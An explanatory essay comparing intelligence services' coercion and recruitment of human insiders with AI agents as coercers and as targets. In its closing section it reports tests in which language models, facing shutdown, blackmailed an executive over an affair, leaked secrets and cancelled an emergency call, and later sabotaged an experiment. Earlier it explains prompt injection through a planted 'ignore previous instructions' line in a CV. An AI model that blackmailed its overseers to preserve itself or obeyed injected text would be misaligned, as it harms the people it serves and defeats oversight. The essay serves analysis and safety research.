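# Coercion and recruitment of human insiders by intelligence services, compared with AI agents as coercers and as targets

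## What do coercion and recruitment mean for a person and for an AI agent?

An intelligence service can obtain another state's secrets by getting someone who already has access to them, such as an official, a soldier or an engineer at a defence contractor, to pass them on. Some people do so for money or out of conviction, and others because an officer has threatened them or lied to them about who is asking. Organisations now also give access to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files or code. In laboratory tests since 2025, some of these models have blackmailed the people they worked for. An outsider can also turn an AI agent against the organisation that runs it.

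An insider is a person or an AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's information or systems, regardless of loyalty. A loyal archivist is an insider, and so is an AI agent that sorts a ministry's mail.

### Three meanings of "agent"

In espionage, an agent is a person who secretly works for an intelligence service. The term usually excludes the career officers who direct agents. In law and economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, as an estate agent does for a homeowner. In computing, an agent is a program that takes actions as well as producing text.

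One diplomat can act for her government, secretly pass its cables to a foreign service, and use a program to search the archive for them. From here on, the spy is a recruited source, the intelligence officer who directs the spy is a handler, and the software is an AI agent. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an insider should follow. The diplomat's principal is her ministry, not the foreign service, even if she faithfully does what the service asks.

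### What counts as coercion

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Most modern discussion goes back to "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis, with six conditions that must all hold.

Suppose that a foreign officer has photographs of an official's affair and wants a file from her. Nozick wrote about keeping someone from doing a thing, so the thing to be prevented here is her refusal. The officer coerces her if:

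- he aims to keep her from refusing;
- he communicates a claim to her;
- the claim indicates that, if she refuses, he will do something (send the photographs to her husband) that makes refusing less attractive to her than complying;
- she finds the claim credible;
- she does not refuse;
- part of her reason is to make it less likely that he sends the photographs.

The last condition is not met if the official already despised her government and would have handed over the file anyway. In that case, the officer threatened her but did not coerce her. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the similar case of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

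Nozick's analysis leaves out direct force. Some theorists object to this because a prison holds people by walls as well as by penalties for escape. Kiener accordingly separates physical coercion from "volitional" coercion, which works through threats. The volitional kind is the relevant one for insiders because it depends on their cooperation. A burglar can break open an official's safe without the official's help, and an intruder can steal an AI agent's password without the agent doing anything.

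Philosophers also disagree about threats that fail. On Nozick's account, which most theorists follow here, an official who defies the officer has faced only attempted coercion. Others, including the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, focus on the coercer's technique and count the threat as coercion whether or not it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in support of this second view that a threat's success may depend on the target's mood that day. If a test of an AI agent ends when the model sends an executive a blackmail message, nobody has given in, so "attempted coercion" is the accurate term, although the model's action would have been the same had the executive complied.

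*Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, also distinguishes a threat from a warning by the speaker's reason for deciding to bring about the harm. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he will fail is warning him, because the teacher would fail lazy work in any case. A blackmailer is making a threat, because he decides to publish in order to make refusal worse. The handout concedes that critics may find the line unstable, since the teacher also speaks up to change what the student does. The same problem can make it hard to classify a message in which an AI agent tells an executive that it will report his misconduct to the board. The classification depends on whether the agent would report the misconduct anyway or is using the prospect of a report to change his mind about something else.

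### Threats and offers

An intelligence officer might tell an official "give me the file or I will publish your secret" or "give me the file and I will pay you." Both proposals have the same logical structure, because each ties a consequence to her choice. The first is a threat and the second an offer because they differ in whether the consequence she would like less leaves her worse off than some starting point, which philosophers call the baseline. Without the officer's proposal, she would have kept her secret and received no money from him. Publication would therefore leave her worse off than the baseline, while not being paid would not.

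The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave prefers not to be beaten, the proposal counts as a threat.

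Recruitment produces several cases near this line.

A handler who has paid a recruited source every month now says that the payments will end unless she brings something more sensitive. Nozick argued that a drug supplier who attaches a new condition to the usual supply is making a threat, because the buyer has come to expect the drug. The handout questions this, since a shop that raises the price of bread makes a worse offer but does not threaten anyone. If the handler also says he will expose her, she is worse off on either view.

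An officer offers to pay for a sick child's treatment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that an offer is coercive when the only alternative is unacceptable, even if the person making it did nothing to cause the situation. For the philosopher David Zimmerman, the officer must also be keeping the parent from something better, for example by blocking other treatment. Under the definition used here, the offer alone is recruitment by reward. It becomes coercion when the officer threatens to take away treatment that the child would otherwise have had.

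If the official's secret is a crime, reporting it is legitimate and she has no moral claim to conceal it. On a moral baseline, the threat to report therefore seems to take nothing from her that she was entitled to. Kiener describes some theorists' answer, which is that linking the report to an unrelated demand is illegitimate. The simpler definition also counts the threat as coercive, without a moral judgement, because the official ends up worse off if she refuses.

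That definition also leaves open whether coercion is wrong in other cases. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, although theorists who build wrongfulness into the concept would deny it. The definition doesn't settle who is to blame either. As Kiener notes, a threat to break someone's window may be a wrongful interference and still not excuse killing a person. Similarly, an official who gives up the names of her country's sources because an intelligence officer threatens to expose her affair has been coerced, but she may still be responsible for what she did.

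### What a threat needs in order to work

Nozick's conditions come down to four practical requirements:

- something that the target values, such as a marriage, a career, a relative's safety or their own liberty;
- a power to harm it that the target finds credible;
- a demand, which tells the target what to do;
- a belief on the target's part that doing it will avert the harm, or at least make it less likely.

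Leverage is whatever makes a threat effective, such as a secret, a relative within reach, or control over a career. The power behind the threat need not be real. According to the handout, a successful bluff coerces, so an officer with no compromising photographs can still coerce an official who believes they exist. Real photographs are useless, however, if the threat is to show them to a husband who already knows.

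A coercer can most easily undermine the last requirement. If the official expects the officer to publish no matter what she does, or to return every month with a larger demand, complying protects her little and she has less reason to do it. A coercer therefore has to convince the target both that the harm will follow if she refuses and that it won't if she complies.

Describing an AI agent as a coercer requires few assumptions about its inner life, because the agent only has to send a message containing a demand and a consequence, and the person who reads it feels the fear. The requirements are harder to apply when the AI agent is the target, because "values" and "believes" have no settled meaning for a language model. An observer can still check whether the agent's behaviour changes when someone threatens it.

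### Recruitment without threats

Recruitment means getting an insider to serve an outside party, through reward, belief, friendship, deception or coercion. Coercion can also occur without recruitment, for example when an insider threatens a superior to protect their own job and no outside party is involved.

Persuasion gives the target reasons and leaves them no worse off if they are unconvinced. Reward makes the target better off than they would otherwise be. Deception works on what the target believes. Coercion requires the target to understand a threat, but deception works best when the target does not notice it, and this difference matters a good deal for AI agents. Deception and coercion can overlap, since a bluff is a threat that relies on a lie about the power to harm.

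In false-flag recruitment, the recruiter deceives the insider about whom they are serving. An engineer might believe he is advising a friendly country's research institute while his reports go to a hostile service. No one has threatened him, and he would perhaps have refused to work for that service at any price.

### What an AI agent reads, and whose instructions it follows

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small unit (a token) at a time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task is done.

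The model's context is everything it has available to read at a given moment. This normally includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the documents and messages it has opened, and the results of its earlier actions. Much of this can come from strangers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists web pages, email bodies, support tickets, product descriptions and text passed on by other AI agents among the material an attacker might have written.

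Developers train their models to treat these parts of the context differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude's principals are the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes principals as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, which is weaker than saying Claude must obey them.

OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), combines fixed "root-level" rules with defaults that developers or users can change. Each instruction has a level of authority, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. In one of its two examples, a fixed rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb. In the other, the model should generally mock a user who asks for it, because the policy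 against abuse ranks below his request. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the order in an earlier version, with untrusted text at the bottom.

A ministry works in much the same way. An official follows the law, then her minister, then her head of department. She may learn something useful from a letter by a member of the public, but she does not have to obey it, even if the writer phrases it as an order.

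### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a list of requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter feeds the CV in.

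This can work because the model learns its ranking of instructions in training, and nothing in its design enforces that ranking. In a database, engineers can keep commands and data in separate channels, so that a customer's name is never run as a command, but a language model receives both through one channel. David C points out that the model only predicts the next token, and that training it to favour real instructions adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

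He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy's account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy writes that customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for his notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

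The customer had no right to access that file but did not break into anything. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not indicate which one it was using. He proposed attaching each permission to a particular file and purpose. David C thinks designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy this way, but that a language model remains "inherently confusable".

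An AI agent with a payment tool has the same fault. Mellafe Zuvic describes software that checks that the tool exists and the request has the right form, but not whether this account should receive this money. An attacker who plants an account number in a support ticket can then get a payment they had no authority to order.

Security writers, including David C, sometimes say that an attacker has "coerced" the program. This isn't coercion in the sense defined above, because the hidden line in the CV contains no threat. Prompt injection is closer to deception. Its nearest human counterpart is false-flag recruitment, though a human recruit usually knows that he has taken on a new relationship, while an AI agent may carry out the planted step as though it were part of its assigned task. An attacker could also put a threat into the planted text, and experiments could test whether that makes the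 attack more effective.

### Who plays which part

The table compares the official with the photographs to a generic case of an AI agent as coercer. The agent manages an executive's email and learns from the messages that he plans to shut it down and that he is hiding something. It writes to him that the secret will come out unless he drops the plan.

| Role | Blackmailed official | Model that blackmails an executive |
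|---|---|---|
| Has access to the organisation's information | The official | The AI agent, through the mailbox it manages; the executive has access too |
| Holds the leverage | The foreign service, which found the secret from outside | The AI agent, which found the secret in the course of its work |
| Faces the threat | The official, who is the insider | The executive, who is one of the AI agent's principals |
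| Benefits if the threat works | The foreign service, which gets the file | No outside party; the AI agent stays in operation |

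## How do intelligence services recruit insiders, and how often by coercion?

Intelligence officers describe their ordinary work as a cycle of stages that can take months or years, in contrast to the popular picture of a foreign service finding a guilty secret and using it. The first stage is spotting, or finding people with access to something the service wants. The officer then assesses what a candidate needs, resents or hopes for, and develops a relationship with them under a plausible pretext. In the next stage, the pitch, the officer asks the person to work for the service in secret. If the person agrees, the officer or a colleague becomes their handler. The handler sets tasks, arranges safe contact, and pays and reassures the source until the service ends the arrangement or hands it to someone else.

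An intelligence service can threaten a person when it asks them to cooperate, or later, when a recruited source wants to stop. It can also complete the whole recruitment cycle without making a threat.

### A recruitment without threats: Gregg Bergersen

Gregg Bergersen was a weapons analyst at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon body that oversees sales of military equipment to other countries. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, reconstructs how he came to pass secrets to China.

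Tai Shen Kuo, who recruited Bergersen, was a Louisiana businessman who had emigrated from Taiwan and become an American citizen. Kuo was already supplying a contact in China, whom the American press later identified as an intelligence officer. The contact wanted to know the US government's intentions towards Taiwan. In 2006 Kuo met Bergersen, who worked on this subject and had a Top Secret clearance, at a party in northern Virginia. Bergersen was thinking of leaving government for a well-paid consulting job, and Kuo told him that he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners.

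Over the following months Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and on trips, and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Kuo first asked for public reports from Bergersen's office, then for restricted papers, and then for classified ones, so it is hard to say at which meeting he made the pitch. The FBI eventually hid a camera in Kuo's rental car. In the recording, Bergersen says he will go to jail if anyone finds out, while Kuo promises that he will only take notes and puts a bundle of folded banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Kuo then copied long passages of the report in a restaurant while Bergersen waited in the car.

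Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China, some of it through a courier who worked in Kuo's furniture shop. This was false-flag recruitment, and the deception was quite narrow. Bergersen knew the documents were secret and that he was committing a crime, but Kuo lied to him about who would benefit, choosing a beneficiary that an American official might regard as a friend. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, and Bergersen received a sentence of 57 months.

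Kuo told much the same story to a second man, James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who wrote paid "opinion papers" for him and later returned to a government post. Herbig doubts that Fondren believed it, because Fondren had travelled to China and played golf with Kuo's contact. The false flag may have been more an excuse for Fondren than a deception. Outsiders can't easily tell afterwards whether either man was deceived or used the story as an excuse, so it is also hard to count how often this technique works.

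### MICE and RASCLS

Intelligence officers and researchers often group the reasons people spy under the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Compromise and coercion differ slightly, because damaging photographs compromise an official as soon as a foreign service has them, even if the service never uses them to coerce her.

Bergersen fits the money category and to some extent ego, since he hoped for a better career as well as cash. He blamed his drinking and gambling. Herbig cites several writers who think "money" explains less than it seems to. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, needed $50,000 to pay his debts, but he later said he had also wanted the money as proof that he was not a failure. A psychiatrist who interviewed three other American spies thought an intolerable sense of failure lay behind the financial motive in general.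 That conclusion is based on only three men, each of whom had reason by then to prefer a sympathetic explanation.

MICE is a list of motives and gives an officer little help in deciding what to do at the next lunch. Burkett (2013), in *Rethinking an Old Approach*, an article published by the CIA, proposed a different framework under the name RASCLS. It uses six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, which researchers have since tried on language models as well. The examples below are illustrations of how each principle could apply to recruitment:

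- **Reciprocation.** People feel that they owe something in return for a favour. The recruiter begins with a small service, and the exchange of favours gradually moves towards sensitive information.
- **Authority.** People defer to rank and expertise, so a recruiter may pose as a senior official or a well-connected consultant.
- **Scarcity.** An opportunity looks more valuable if it may soon disappear, such as a partnership in a firm that is about to choose its partners.
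- **Commitment and consistency.** Someone who has taken a small step tends to act in keeping with it. Kuo's requests for public reports before secret ones fit this pattern.
- **Liking.** People help those who flatter them or seem to be like them.
- **Social proof.** People take the behaviour of others as a guide, so it helps if respected colleagues already seem to be writing such papers.

None of the six involves a threat. They also don't explain espionage by themselves, because officials often accept lunches and return favours without giving away secrets. Herbig makes this point about reciprocation, which she expects to produce some helpful response, though perhaps a harmless one. The framework describes technique better than it predicts who will agree.

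### Two recruitments by threat: John Vassall and Deniss Metsavas

John Vassall was a clerk on the naval attaché's staff at the British embassy in Moscow. In 1954 Soviet intelligence drew him into a party with other men, plied him with drink and photographed him having sex. Officers later showed him the pictures and threatened to expose him. He gave them documents in Moscow and kept supplying naval papers after he returned to London, until the police arrested him in September 1962. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

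Sex between men was then a crime in Britain as well as in the Soviet Union, so Vassall could not report the approach to his own embassy without confessing to an offence that would probably have ended his career. British law therefore created much of the leverage over him, even after he left Soviet territory. He also accepted money, which let him live well beyond a clerk's salary. A researcher recording a single motive for Vassall would have to decide whether he continued for the money or whether it only made an existing arrangement easier to bear.

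Deniss Metsavas, an officer in the Estonian Defence Forces, reportedly spent a night with a woman he met while visiting the Russian city of Smolensk in 2007. Men then told him that she had accused him of rape and that he could avoid prison by cooperating. In its summary of a Swedish study, the security website Breached.company appears to describe the same case, that of an unnamed Estonian officer who began spying after a fabricated rape allegation in Russia.

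Unlike Vassall's secret, the crime used against Metsavas was reportedly invented. A service that can stage an accusation doesn't need to find someone with something to hide, but it does need to make the accusation credible. That is far easier in a country where it can plausibly claim to control the police. Once Metsavas had supplied information, he had committed a real offence under Estonian law, so his handlers depended less on the invented one.

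KAPO, the Estonian security service, arrested him in September 2018. Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019) is based partly on a meeting with him about six months later, in the room where KAPO had questioned him. By then a court had convicted him of spying, and he had spent hundreds of hours helping investigators work out what he had given away. He had a clear interest in presenting himself as a victim. The story of the trap may still be true, but an account given in custody is weaker evidence than a record of the threat would be.

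### Why services often prefer inducement to blackmail

A threat loses force when the target expects the demands never to end, and an intelligence service usually wants a long supply of documents.

If the service carries out its threat and publishes the photographs, the official will probably lose her post, and the service will lose its access. She can also confess to her own security officers, who may then use her to feed false information to the people who threatened her. A source who spies for money or out of conviction has less reason to confess.

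A source who resents the handler can also do worse work. The handler can't see what is in the archive and relies on the source to notice what matters, but a resentful source can do only what was asked.

A CIA study of the psychology of espionage, which Herbig quotes, similarly describes how skilled handlers present themselves as able to both reward and protect a source, and use an intense personal relationship to keep the source spying for as long as possible. Herbig's example is Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who gave secrets to Moscow over some 15 years, with interruptions. In March 2000, when his handlers had failed to make contact, he complained in a letter to them, "I hate silence," and asked them to continue.

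Hanssen also reminded his handlers that helping them could now carry the death penalty. A willing source's spying soon becomes a secret far more dangerous than an affair, and the service holds the evidence. The handler may never mention it, but if the source tries to leave, the service can use the first payment or document as leverage. Coercion may therefore matter even in cases that began with an inducement, and court records won't show it if no one had to state the threat.

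Blackmail can still work on people who do not want money and have no sympathy with the foreign state, and it can work quickly. Its drawbacks also matter less when a service wants only one photograph or file and does not care what happens to the person afterwards.

### How often coercion appears among American spies

Herbig's study groups 209 Americans by the year they began spying. Coders recorded each person's strongest motive, which was either the only one or the main one among several. "Divided loyalties" here means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means trying to win someone's favour, often a lover's, relative's or handler's.

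| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Coercion was the strongest motive for 5 of the 209, or about one in forty, and money was the strongest for 102. The study also counts motives of any strength, so someone who spied mainly for money but also under pressure appears under both. On that wider count, coercion played a part for 11 people, or about one in twenty, with seven in the first period, two in the second and two in the third.

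Even in the early Cold War, when coercion was most common, it was the strongest motive for 7% of the Americans in the study. The record therefore does not suggest that intelligence services usually blackmail people into spying.

One reason is that so many of these people offered their services. Of those who began in 1990 or later, about 60% volunteered (39 of the 66 whose route into spying is known). Volunteers usually began by contacting a foreign embassy. Friends or relatives recruited another 11 people, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 16. Herbig's previous study, from 2008, put the share of volunteers since 1990 at two-thirds, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. With numbers this small, a few newly discovered cases can noticeably change the percentages.

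Including volunteers also makes coercion look rarer than it may be as a recruiting method, because nobody had to recruit them. A fairer comparison counts only the people whom foreign services actively recruited. There were 26 in the first period, and if they included all five people whose strongest motive was coercion, the share would be about a fifth. From 1980 onwards, foreign services recruited 31 people, none of whom had coercion as their strongest motive. Threats may therefore have been a fairly ordinary recruiting tool in the early Cold War, although services still recruited most people without them.

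The tables have no row for deception, because false-flag recruitment is something the recruiter does, not the recruit's reason for agreeing. Herbig therefore lists Bergersen's motives as money, ingratiation and the hope of a better career. The figures show how rarely threats moved people to spy, but not how often recruiters lied about whom the information was for.

### Why coercion declined, and how far to trust the figures

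Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, Eastern European governments no longer held the relatives of people who had moved to the West captive, so they could not use those relatives for blackmail. Americans also became more accepting of homosexuality, in law and in everyday life, which made threats like the one against Vassall much weaker. She adds that terrorist groups able to reach into the United States might introduce coercion based on violence.

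Both reasons are plausible, but they don't fully fit the dates. Coercion had already disappeared as a strongest motive among people who began spying between 1980 and 1989, although the Iron Curtain was in place for almost the whole decade. Herbig places the main change in the 1990s. The 1980s stood out in her data for a wave of young servicemen who tried to sell secrets and often failed. They would lower the share of coerced spies even if foreign services worked the same way as before, but they don't explain why the number of coercion cases fell from five to none. That fall may be partly chance.

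The data are also limited to known cases and come almost entirely from public material. They leave out people who resisted blackmail and reported it to a security officer, as well as people who gave in and were never detected. Nobody knows whether coerced spies are easier or harder to catch than others. They might confess sooner or be more careful.

Choosing a main motive also involves judgement. Several coders worked on the database over the years, using a shared codebook and written sources rather than interviews. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective and warns that spies who have been caught tend to present their motives favourably. This bias should inflate the figures for coercion, since "They threatened me" is a better defence than "I wanted the money", yet few of the 209 seem to have given coders reason to record coercion. Shame may have had the opposite effect, particularly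 on men of Vassall's generation who would rather have admitted to greed.

The mix of offences also changed. Almost all the earlier cases were what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing protected national security information to a foreign government. In the latest period that share fell to 78%, as prosecutors brought more cases over leaks to journalists, illegal exports and stolen trade secrets. Leaks to journalists are unlikely to involve blackmail, so the change could explain some of the low recent figure for coercion. It does not explain why coercion was not the strongest motive in any case in the 1980s, when 95% of cases were still classic espionage.

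Finally, the study covers one country and ends in 2015.

### Do European convictions tell a different story?

There has been less research on European spies. In *Espionage by Europeans*, Jonsson (2024) described the earlier literature as mostly studies of single cases, mainly from English-speaking countries. He had previously worked on a Swedish Defence Research Agency (2022) study of 62 people involved in espionage between 2010 and 2021, of whom 42 had been convicted. He called them "the tip of an iceberg".

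The same agency has since published *Spies Among Us* (2026), by Elina Elveborg Lindskog and colleagues, on 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that Russia was behind 47 of the cases and that more than half of those convicted received money. Some had acted under coercion, often involving threats, but the article doesn't give a number, so the European cases can't be compared directly with the American figures.

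Other accounts of the study give a range of motives. According to the trade site Nordic Defence Sector, the main ones were money, ideology, pressure and dissatisfaction with an employer. The researchers looked for blackmail over drug or alcohol problems and found no cases. In Forsal's Polish article *Kim są i jak działają obcy szpiedzy w Europie*, Lindskog names blackmail as one important motive, alongside ambition and money. According to the article, services still use the "honeytrap", in which they seduce someone and then blackmail them with what they have learned. Some now use AI-generated personas to simulate a romance and draw out confidential information.

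A honeytrap therefore shouldn't automatically count as coercion, because a target may reveal secrets to a supposed lover before anyone makes a threat.

The European group also differs from Herbig's in that many of its members were not insiders. Photography was the most common way of collecting information, including pictures of parliament buildings and of military equipment in transit. Lindskog describes a growing use of people, including ordinary criminals, for single jobs. They mostly work for money, may think they are taking part in routine crime, and sometimes don't know who receives the information. She told Nordic Defence Sector that those who hire them do not care whether they get caught.

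This gives services much less reason to cultivate recruits patiently, since there is no long relationship to protect. The reports describe services paying people small sums and leaving the sponsor's identity vague, rather than the increase in blackmail one might expect. Lindskog says that for insiders with access to state secrets, services still use a handler who builds a personal relationship over a long period.

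### Pressure through relatives

The strongest reason to think coercion may be returning comes from Ukraine. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at the Norwegian Defence University College, told Science Norway that many people there have been forced to cooperate with Russia. Some have family ties to Russia. Others carry out a task they believe is unrelated to Russian intelligence, then discover that a handler can use it against them. Recruiters do not always say whom they work for.

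The pressure on Røseth's first group resembles the Cold War leverage that Herbig thought had gone. The border has moved, but a hostile state can again reach the relatives of people on the other side. Recruitment in his second group begins with a false flag and ends in coercion, so a researcher who recorded only the first approach would miss the threat.

His remarks are an expert's impression, not a count, and Ukraine is at war with the state doing the recruiting. The American data suggest some caution about applying his remarks elsewhere. Of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, 31 had relatives abroad, compared with 18 of 74 in the 1980s. Over the same period, the number of people for whom coercion played any part stayed at two. Foreign ties more often went together with divided loyalties. However, the figures don't show where the relatives lived, and a Russian officer can't easily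 use a relative in Canada to coerce someone.

Governments nevertheless treat such ties as a possible weakness when they decide who may see classified information. Spain, for example, withdrew access from a serviceman who had concealed his marriage to a Russian woman, as European Pravda's *У Швеції колишнього ІТ-консультанта війська визнали винним у шпигунстві на РФ* (2026) mentions in passing.

### A Swedish case from 2025–2026

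Euronews' *Swedish army consultant on trial for attempted spying for Russia* (2026) covered the opening in June of the trial of a 34-year-old IT specialist who had worked as a consultant to the Swedish army between 2018 and 2022. On 29 July a Stockholm court found him guilty of trying to pass classified information to Russian intelligence during a trip to Moscow in late 2025.

He had contacted two Russian services before he travelled. He wanted political asylum and Russian citizenship in return for the information. Investigators found that he had used the AI model Claude to draft a document arguing for his protection. The court also found that he had serious mental health problems and ordered psychiatric treatment. He still denies the charges.

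In Herbig's terms he was a volunteer, and there is no sign that anyone threatened him. His case also fits poorly under MICE, since he was asking for a new country, not cash. One conviction can't show how common coercion has become since 2015, but it does show that an insider can still have something to offer three years after his access formally ended.

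## What happened when models held secrets about the people they worked for?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's tested abilities and risks. The card described a test in which the model learned a damaging secret about an engineer. The model often made threats, although no outside party had recruited it and nobody had told it to threaten anyone. The following month Anthropic published a larger study in which models from other developers behaved in much the same way.

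### The engineer's affair

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model's standing instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

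In many runs the model attempted to coerce the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic also varied how the emails described the new system. The model attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system did not share the model's values, but it still did so in 84% of runs when they described a more capable system that did. Earlier Claude models attempted blackmail less often, though still in a noticeable share of runs.

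Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". The system card calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". Both can be true because 84% is the rate of blackmail in one situation that the researchers built to produce it, while "rare" describes the model's conduct across the whole assessment. A company cannot tell from either description how often its own AI agent would end up in such a situation.

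When the model had other ways to influence the decision, such as emailing pleas to senior staff, it strongly preferred them. The researchers removed those options, so the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

It also acted openly. After dozens of test variants and dozens of hours of reading transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers had seen only obvious attempts at self-preservation. They argued that they were unlikely to be missing many subtle ones, because a model that tended to hide such attempts should sometimes have hidden one poorly enough for them to notice. This argument depends on how well the reviewers could recognise a partly hidden attempt.

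### The study of 16 models

The June 2025 study ran similar tests on 16 models. In the main test, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, each model controlled an email account at a fictional company, had a harmless business goal, and could send messages without human approval. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Models threatened to tell his wife and his superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown.

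The researchers used two triggers, separately and together. One was a threat to the model's continued operation, and the other was a conflict between its assigned goal and a change in the company's direction. For example, a model instructed to promote American interests might learn that the company had adopted a "global perspective". Some tests used only the goal conflict, with no threat of shutdown.

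In a second scenario, which Anthropic called corporate espionage, the model could leak the company's confidential information to a competitor. No one makes a threat, so this is not coercion, and no competitor has to approach the model first. The nearest human equivalent is a volunteer who contacts a foreign embassy. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the study saying that models from every developer turned to blackmail, leaking or other harmful insider behaviour in at least some cases. Neither Willison nor TechTalks gives a rate for the espionage scenario, so their accounts don't show whether models leaked secrets as often as they made threats.

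Willison reproduces the blackmail rates for five models, along with rates from a third scenario that the researchers called highly unrealistic. In that scenario, the executive is trapped in an overheating server room, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
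| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 94% |

The chart that Willison reproduces covers only these five models, so the range of 79% to 96% may not hold for the other 11. Later writers sometimes apply it to all 16, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) does. Models differed a good deal in the server-room scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview in 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

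*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also notes that the models often disobeyed direct commands not to do harm. On this evidence, adding a line against blackmail to an AI agent's standing instructions would not be enough to prevent it.

### Whether the model thought the situation was real

A model that recognises a test might behave badly because nothing is at stake, or behave well because it thinks someone is watching. The researchers therefore examined Claude Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. Willison reports that the model blackmailed the executive far more often when it had written that the situation was a real deployment.

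This makes it harder to dismiss the result as role-play in an obviously fictional scenario. If anything, the overall rate could understate how often Claude Opus 4 would have acted this way in a situation it treated as real.

The comparison has two weaknesses, however. First, the researchers could not control which runs had the belief. They could only sort the runs by what the model had written, and whatever led it to write "this is real" may also have made it more likely to send the threat. Second, the chain of thought is an imperfect guide to what drives a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's reasoning text was generally consistent with its actions but often left out information that had influenced them.

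*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published a year later, found no such clear difference in another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a simulated AI laboratory, the model sometimes secretly sabotaged an experiment that it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Twenty runs are too few to settle the matter, and the behaviour was sabotage, not blackmail.

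### What newer models do in the original test

Blackmail has largely disappeared from the original scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning that it never blackmails anyone in it. Lynch and colleagues add that Claude system cards published since the original study report substantial progress.

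An independent replication had a similar result. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, rebuilt the blackmail and espionage scenarios with the same kinds of instructions and email tools as the published versions. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model ran each scenario three times with an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and three times with a longer prompt that asked it to name everyone affected and what remained uncertain. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action.

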